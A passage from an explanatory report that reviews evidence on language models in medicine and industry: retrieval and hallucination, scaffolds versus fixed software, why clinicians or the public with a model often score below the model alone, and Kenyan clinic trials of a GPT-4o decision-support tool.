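| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |
| All five | 42% | 4% | 0.64 |

Retrieval reduced hallucinations in every model. It improved accuracy substantially in the three models that had scored lowest without it, but the gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance. Those two had less room to improve because they already scored above 4 out of 5.

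The 42 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination. The judge model counted any claim that contradicted the guideline or established knowledge, including ordinary mistakes. In an earlier round with a partly different set of systems, surgeons had found hallucinations in only 1.3 to 11.3 per cent of answers. A system with access to the guideline scored 7.3 per cent in that round, worse than three of the four models without it. The surgeons' later ratings agreed closely with the judge's, but by then they could tell 98.5 per cent of the time whether an answer had used the guideline, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

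The fall from 42 to 4 per cent is too large and consistent to dismiss, but the questions suited retrieval unusually well. The researchers wrote all of them from the same guideline they gave the models. About a third asked for details such as the strength of a recommendation, which a model without the document has to remember or guess. The experiment shows that a model makes far fewer errors when it has the right page, but provides much less evidence about how a model would handle patients whose problems the guideline does not cover.

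Retrieval can also make answers worse if it supplies the wrong passages. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, searched a much larger collection that included research papers, textbooks and Wikipedia. Medical experts judged only 22 per cent of the retrieved passages relevant. The models, GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B, cited irrelevant passages almost twice as often as relevant ones, and the factual accuracy of their answers fell by up to 6 per cent. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query reversed the loss on harder question sets. Current models are probably less easily misled, but they still need the right passage. The system built by Vollmer and colleagues, which searched a single 156-page document, found the relevant section for 92 per cent of questions.

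### When ordinary software is the better choice

A scaffold makes a model less able when it withholds information, adds distracting material or blocks tasks the model could have done. Blocking tasks may still be worthwhile. Suppose that 80 of every 100 questions at a power plant fall within the eight supported searches. Suppose also that the scores from GE Vernova's test are shares of correct answers, and that the agent would get 60 per cent of the 20 questions outside those searches right.

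| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed plans | 75 | 5 | 20 |

The agent gives more correct answers, but even if a wrong answer cancels out only one correct answer, the fixed plans score higher, 70 to 60. The engineers still have to trace the 20 declined questions by hand. If the plant's engineers mostly asked unusual questions, the assistant would decline so often that the agent might be worth its extra errors.

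An ordinary program is the better choice for a step when someone can specify in advance exactly what the step should do and the necessary data already exists in structured form. Tracing a signal through a table of connections and checking a dose against a limit both meet these conditions. Interpreting an engineer's hurried question does not, because nobody can list all the ways to ask it. A more capable model would add little to the first two tasks, since the program already does them correctly if its data and rules are right.

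Sometimes nobody knows the right steps until people have used the system for a while. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes letting an agent handle new kinds of work, then extracting the steps that proved reliable and turning them into fixed code. It estimates that a task takes 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents run it, 1,000 to 5,000 when a model handles only certain stages, and none when it runs entirely as code. An operator can check the code like any other program, but has to notice when conditions change and the old steps no longer suit them.

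Where the steps vary too much to fix in advance, ordinary software can still check the agent's plan. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) added a program that rejects badly formed plans before they run and a check that stops the work once the results are sufficient. Across 261 industrial scenarios, the share of tasks accomplished rose from 63.8 to 70.6 per cent, and the average number of tool calls fell from 11.81 to 6.82. Checking a plan's form will not, however, catch a well-formed plan that is wrong for the problem.

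## Why do people with a capable model often do worse than the model alone?

GE Vernova's assistant leaves the final decision to an engineer, and most language models that give advice in critical work also depend on a person. The person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. Medical researchers have measured how much performance is lost at these two steps by comparing scores on the same cases for a model alone, people using it, and people without it. People with a model usually do better than people without one, but they rarely do better than the model alone.

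### Members of the public with a chatbot

The Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to assess medical problems as if they had the symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

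Each participant handled up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

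| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | Participant named one at the end | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | – | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

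The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average, but the people who used them did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. That ratio still implies that fewer than half of the control group's answers included a relevant condition.

With every model, participants chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3 per cent. This gap of at least 12 points is much smaller than the gap of at least 60 points for identifying conditions, perhaps partly because of the scoring. An answer about conditions counted as correct if any condition listed was relevant, so a model that lists five has an advantage over participants, who listed only 1.33 on average. Choosing a course of action is the fairer comparison because it allows only one answer, and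 that choice also determines whether someone with bleeding around the brain reaches hospital in time.

### Where the right answers went

Part of the loss happened because participants left out facts the model needed. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but did not say exactly where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

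Some participants narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models also made mistakes that had little to do with the participants. For example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants included one in their final answer at most about half the time (34.5 ÷ 65.7 = 0.53 for GPT-4o, and slightly less for the other two models). The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

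Part of the fault lies with the model, which offered users two or three explanations, most of them wrong, and left them to choose. A doctor who did the same with a patient would not be doing the job well.

### Exam questions and simulated users

Recruiting a thousand people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the result. For the first, they gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent, but their scores poorly predicted how well people did using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right.

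The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3 per cent, both well above the real participants' rates.

Developers could not correct for the test's optimism by subtracting a constant amount, because the test also failed to show which scenarios would cause trouble. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher on the course of action and no higher on conditions. The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

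Simulations may work better when the people being studied are real. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with a model that played the patient by voice. The doctors had a diagnostic assistant in some consultations and not in others. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of cases with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent if they could not, although that difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the assistant's maker, and the doctors without it could not look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice is probably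 smaller than the measured one.

### Newer models

Participants in the Oxford study used three 2024 models between August and October of that year. Current models are far stronger, but in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the Oxford researchers, a family doctor, says that studies of newer models in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. The closest later studies with real users had more encouraging results, though each covers only part of what the Oxford study measured.

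*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can recover the facts users leave out. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots normally do. The other four drew out more information with follow-up questions. The agent succeeded if its five suggested diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a clinician.

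The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57 per cent more accurate than the version that let the user lead. The two that followed a doctor's standard questions reached 77.5 per cent and the two that chose their own reached 72.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. It therefore looks as if changing the scaffold's instructions could repair much of the first loss in the Oxford study. But Google both built the agent and ran the study, and only 1,228 of the users reported a diagnosis to compare with. Breda and colleagues also scored the agent's list rather than the users' conclusions, so a case could count as a success even if the user ignored a correct diagnosis.

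People seem willing to answer the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), another study of a Google system, 130 participants found a model that asked for missing context more helpful than the ordinary version.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with newer models on biology tasks. Novices with language models did better than a control group, unlike in the Oxford study, but worse than the models alone on many of the tasks. They may have relied on the models too little.

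### Doctors with a model

Doctors know which symptoms matter, but in the first well-known trial they still lost almost all of the model's advantage. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 physicians. It did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than either half.

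Later trials had better results. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases based on real patients. Management decisions often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or order only follow-up scans if the patient does not have long to live. The physicians received the facts in stages, and graders scored their answers against experts' lists of appropriate decisions.

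Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent, those with only conventional resources scored 35.7 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 per cent. The trial therefore found no clear difference between physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone. But it included only 25 answers from the model alone, so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

Physicians scored higher with the model, but they took about two minutes longer over cases that otherwise took eleven or twelve. They also wrote longer answers, and graders gave points for good decisions without deducting any for bad ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. In a separate rating of possible harm, the two groups were almost the same, and 7.7 per cent of answers written with the model were rated as potentially causing severe harm, compared with 7.5 per cent of those written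 without it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the clinician or the model analyses a case first. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its diagnoses with the clinician's and criticise both. Of 70 clinicians, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first and could then revise it. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

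Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the model answered first, and 82 per cent when they answered first and then revised their answers with the model's help. The second group had scored 75 per cent before revising, so some of their improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. The model alone averaged 87 per cent, but neither the clinicians' shortfall against it nor the difference between the two orders was statistically significant.

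When the clinician answered first, the clinician's diagnoses influenced the model's, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when they were in its input and 3 per cent of the time when they were not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the clinician's diagnoses from the model until it has answered.

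Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 trial. Unaided clinicians and the model alone both scored about the same as before, so the larger benefit probably came from the workflow rather than a better model. Greater familiarity with generative AI may also have helped, because only 8 per cent of the clinicians had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

Training may have a large effect too. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians who had taken a course on AI. Those with a model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those without. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews published that year and reports that clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one on several diagnostic measures, but that the size of the benefit varies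 and many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

A person can waste a model's ability by rejecting its correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. The opposite error, over-reliance, is accepting wrong advice. A remedy for one error can easily make the other worse.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) measured under-reliance on GPT-5 among 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Participants with the model included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5 per cent of difficult cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for those without it and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the model's suggestion was right, the participant corrected the answer in only 85 of 178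 cases. Over-reliance was rare, with only one of 69 answers that were right at first becoming wrong after a bad suggestion.

Another trial found much more over-reliance, but with errors deliberately planted in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group whose advice had no planted errors. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically, so such training does not reliably protect doctors from bad advice. However, a model that was wrong half the time would not stay in use for long, and doctors may be less watchful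 with one that errs once in fifty cases.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

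In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in the same people. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answers and sources given by a retrieval system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answers. The paper reports counts of the outcomes for all 736 cases.

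| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians improved from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but the model alone was right in 87.5 per cent of cases (644 of 736). Whether a pair beats its model depends on two groups of cases:

pair's accuracy − model's accuracy = share where only the pair is right − share where only the model is right

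The physicians' final answers were right in 31 cases where the model was wrong (4.2 per cent of the total) and wrong in 67 cases where the model was right (9.1 per cent), so they scored 4.9 points lower than the model alone. They would have reached 94 per cent if they had always known whether to trust their own answer or the model's, because at least one of the two was right in 692 cases.

The same formula shows why people find it harder to improve on a better model. If a model is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who corrects every error adds one percentage point of accuracy. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules one in fifty of the correct answers, that takes away about two points, leaving the pair about one point less accurate than the model alone.

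Citations made the physicians more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was right. When their own answer was wrong, they adopted a correct one in 77 per cent of cases if a source seemed to support it, and in 34 per cent if none did. When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the advice, and in 23 of 25 if none did. Showing sources is a common way to let users check a model, but a physician who sees a relevant-looking source may stop checking too soon.

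A more promising aid warns people about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Like any check by other models, the warning would be less useful for mistakes that all the models tend to make.

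### Removing the human

In each of these trials with doctors, the model alone had the highest score.

| Task and model | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing patients, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 answering first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 answering second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
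| Skin disease, Llama 4 Scout with retrieval | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, but the last two are harder to explain that way. They suggest letting the model decide alone, provided that it would receive the same information without the doctor and that the errors doctors catch are not much more harmful than the ones they add. In the dermatology study, removing the physicians would have eliminated 67 errors they added and brought back 31 they caught. If each of the 31 would do more than about twice as much harm as each of the 67, patients would be better off with the physicians. The study did not rate the harm of the errors, so it cannot show which arrangement is better, even for the questions it used.

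In some tasks, a camera may well supply everything a specialist would look at, and a wrong answer may lead only to an unnecessary further test. A specialist who often overrules a better model on such a task is probably doing harm. A person's judgement may also weaken after years of following a model, which would make that person less useful as a check.

In written medical cases, as in exam questions, somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. A model's accuracy on them is therefore little evidence that it would receive the same information in most medical work. For this reason, Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their results do not justify replacing clinicians, even though GPT-5 beat the participants by a wide margin.

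Models do much worse when they have to gather the facts themselves. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro named the correct diagnosis in 69 per cent of cases when it had all the information and in 35 per cent when it had to ask for it. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a similar pattern in a study of models including GPT-5 and Grok 4. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, but more than 80 per cent of the time they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses early in a case, when they had little information.

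Removing the doctor also leaves the patient to describe the problem and act on the advice, which is roughly what the Oxford study tested. Google's study of interviewing agents suggests that a model can do some of the questioning. Clinicians who read the agent's interviews produced less accurate lists of diagnoses than the agent did, although they might have asked different questions themselves. The agent could not examine anyone, and some illnesses cannot be identified without a physical examination or a laboratory test.

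A fair test of removing the doctor would compare a model working directly with patients against doctors using the same model, and would judge both on more than the written record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* partly did this in two Nigerian clinics by having physicians examine the same patients as the health workers and using laboratory tests to check the workers' plans.

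## Do patients fare better when clinicians have a language model?

Doctors give better answers to written cases when they have a model, but this does not show that their patients recover more often. The most direct evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship. Overlapping groups of researchers tested models on written Kenyan cases and followed Penda's patients after real visits. The models did far better than clinicians on the written cases, but the benefit to patients of giving clinicians a model was too small or too uncertain to detect.

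### Answers on paper

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases that nurses in three counties had written to reflect the patients they see. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without being told who had written each one.

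| Quality | Doctors' average | Range of the five models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Could do little harm if wrong | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Adds nothing irrelevant | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |
| Avoids demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91 to 4.94 |

The models scored higher on nine of the eleven qualities and about the same on the last two in the table.

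Part of the gap comes from how the researchers set the task. The doctors wrote by hand for 10 to 15 minutes, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their typical answer was 100 words. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and the models' typical answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer has more room for warnings and follow-up steps, and raters may have guessed from the length that a model wrote it. More than half of the doctors also had less than a year of experience. The raters often disagreed with one another, but gaps of more than a point on a five-point scale are too large to dismiss as noise.

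KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model diagnosed real emergency patients from their hospital records more accurately than two experienced physicians. The patients had already been treated, so the model could not have helped or harmed them. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, who was not involved in the study, said the open question was how to bring such a model into clinical work so that it improves care.

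### The clinic trial

Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for a minor issue or red for a critical one. The clinician decides how to respond.

From April to July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

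Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. Without adjustment, the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). The trial's main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, found lower odds with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent interval 0.55 to 1.08).

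Agweyu and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups of patients were split differently between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

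An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen. In each clinic, the tool reduces treatment failure by a quarter.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The total is higher with the tool only because most patients in that group went to the clinic with sicker patients. The adjustment is roughly equivalent to comparing patients within each clinic, which removes this distortion.

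The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, although a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves less confidence. Further adjustment for details such as patients' ages and diagnoses moved the odds ratio only slightly, to 0.72. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

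### What the trial can rule out

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, or an odds ratio of about 0.5. The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 narrowly excludes a halving, but it includes anything from a 45 per cent fall in the odds of failure to an 8 per cent rise. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. That range comes from a different statistical method and includes a halving (10 fewer), so a very large benefit is unlikely but still possible.

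Someone with no prior opinion who saw only the adjusted result would put the chance of some benefit at about 94 per cent, though that benefit could be too small to matter.

A larger trial would narrow the range, but the number of patients needed grows quickly as the outcome becomes rarer. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, a common approximation is:

patients per group ≈ 16 × p ÷ d²

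Here p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. If both rates fall to a tenth and the relative benefit stays the same, p and d also fall to a tenth, and the number of patients needed grows tenfold.

| Effect to detect | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure halves | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4,800 |
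| Treatment failure falls by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 22,400 |
| Hospital admissions and deaths fall by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | 112,000 |

The number of patients actually needed is higher, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients. The trial's planners multiplied their patient numbers by 1.5 to allow for this.

Only 31 patients in the analysis were admitted to hospital or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without. The interval for the odds ratio, from 0.30 to 1.94, includes both a large benefit and a near doubling of the odds. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gives a figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises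 a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. NPR applies the figure to treatment failure in general, but it fits hospital admissions and deaths much better.

The same lack of precision limits what the trial shows about safety. Independent reviewers linked none of the serious events to the tool. Assuming they would have recognised such an event, finding none among 4,693 patients puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate at about 6 in 10,000, by the 3/n rule. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a rate at that limit would mean about 250 such events a year.

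Penda could reasonably use the tool without waiting for a larger trial. GPT-4o cost 4 cents per patient. If the tool prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs 8 dollars. If it prevents only 1, the cost is 40 dollars. These figures leave out the software, the training and the clinicians' time. The case for the tool is weaker for a health service that would first have to set up the software and training, and could spend the same money on something already shown to work.

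### From the alert to the prescription

The two Kenyan studies differ in too many ways to serve as a before-and-after measurement of how much ability is lost between a test and a clinic.

| | Written cases | Clinic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 51 doctors, most with under a year's experience | 103 clinical officers |
| Clinician's task | Advise a nurse in writing | Examine and treat a patient |
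| Models | o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma | GPT-4o |
| Model's role | Answers alone | Comments on the clinician's notes |
| Measure | Experts' ratings of the answer | Treatment failure within 14 days |

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-alert outputs from the trial. They rated 91.8 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Bad advice was therefore not the main obstacle to helping patients, at least for the problems that the tool flagged as critical.

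Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of these 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully or ignored it in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have involved advice that they followed in part. Partial adoption was therefore the most common problem. A clinician might, for example, order the blood test that the tool recommends but leave an unnecessary antibiotic on the prescription.

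The panel worked from records, so some of these decisions may have been better than they looked. For example, a clinician may skip a recommended test because the patient cannot pay for it, but not record the reason. Such unrecorded reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 cases, but the true share of unjustified decisions is probably lower than 71.6 per cent.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version of the tool. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of visits, yet clinicians made no changes in 62 per cent. Getting clinicians to follow the advice more often would not solve the problem by itself, because they also follow bad advice.

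Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the responses, and clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of them. The tool also helped remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits. It therefore reduced risk in 51 more visits than it added risk, or about 3.5 per cent of the total. This count treats all risks as equally serious, which they were not. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

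The tool made some mistakes because it lacked local context. It read "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, though this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician who sees a few mistakes like these may reasonably take the next alert less seriously.

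### Better notes, similar treatment

The panel also compared 2,000 visits with and without the tool. The odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high, and the odds of a comprehensive note were 1.68 times as high. All three differences were statistically significant.

These are process measures, and the panel judged all of them from the written record. A clinician who gives the right treatment but writes little will score worse than one who gives the same treatment and explains it. The tool asked for missing details, and clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be better writing rather than better care.

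Measures closer to what clinicians actually did changed much less. The first four odds ratios in the table have intervals that include 1.

| Measure | Odds ratio with the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Incorrect use of malaria drugs | 0.76 | 0.17 to 3.43 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Diagnosis of acute malnutrition in children | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.64 |
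| Identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.98 |

The intervals for malaria drugs and antibiotics are so wide that we can infer little about whether prescribing changed. The diabetes result was significant, but in the unexpected direction. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had identified some of these patients as already diabetic, so clinicians no longer recorded them as only at risk.

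Defenders of the tool could argue that two weeks is too short to see its benefits, and a case described by NPR supports them. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a congenital defect. Without the alert, she says, she would have sent him home. If she had, his cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial would then have counted the visit as a success.

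The argument is less convincing for common chronic diseases, where most of the benefit of treatment comes years later. If the tool were preventing strokes in the long run, clinicians who had it would probably find and treat more high blood pressure. The trial showed no sign that they did, although a small increase is still possible.

The tool may have saved money. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost. Since clinicians prescribed antibiotics about as often as before, they may have chosen cheaper ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and made several others like it, so the saving needs confirmation.

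### What coaching changed

An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

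Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, 13 per cent fewer treatment errors and 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the patient's history. OpenAI, which supplies the model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Two raters judging the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a larger fall in treatment errors, 19 to 22 per cent, but a model may give higher ratings to notes that another model helped to shape, so the physicians' figure is safer to rely on.

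In the first month, clinicians mostly left the tool's warnings unresolved. The final signal was still red in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same as in a comparison group where the tool ran silently and clinicians could not see the signals. This was partly because some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and were reluctant to reverse what they had already told the patient. The tool also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once.

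Penda made the tool faster, appointed experienced users as coaches, and sent each clinician a score showing how often they left warnings unresolved and how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended in red then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month and 13 per cent afterwards, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A clinician can turn a red signal green by writing a fuller note, so a better score does not always mean the patient received different care.

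Even with this effort, Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt. About a week after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients. Only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size.

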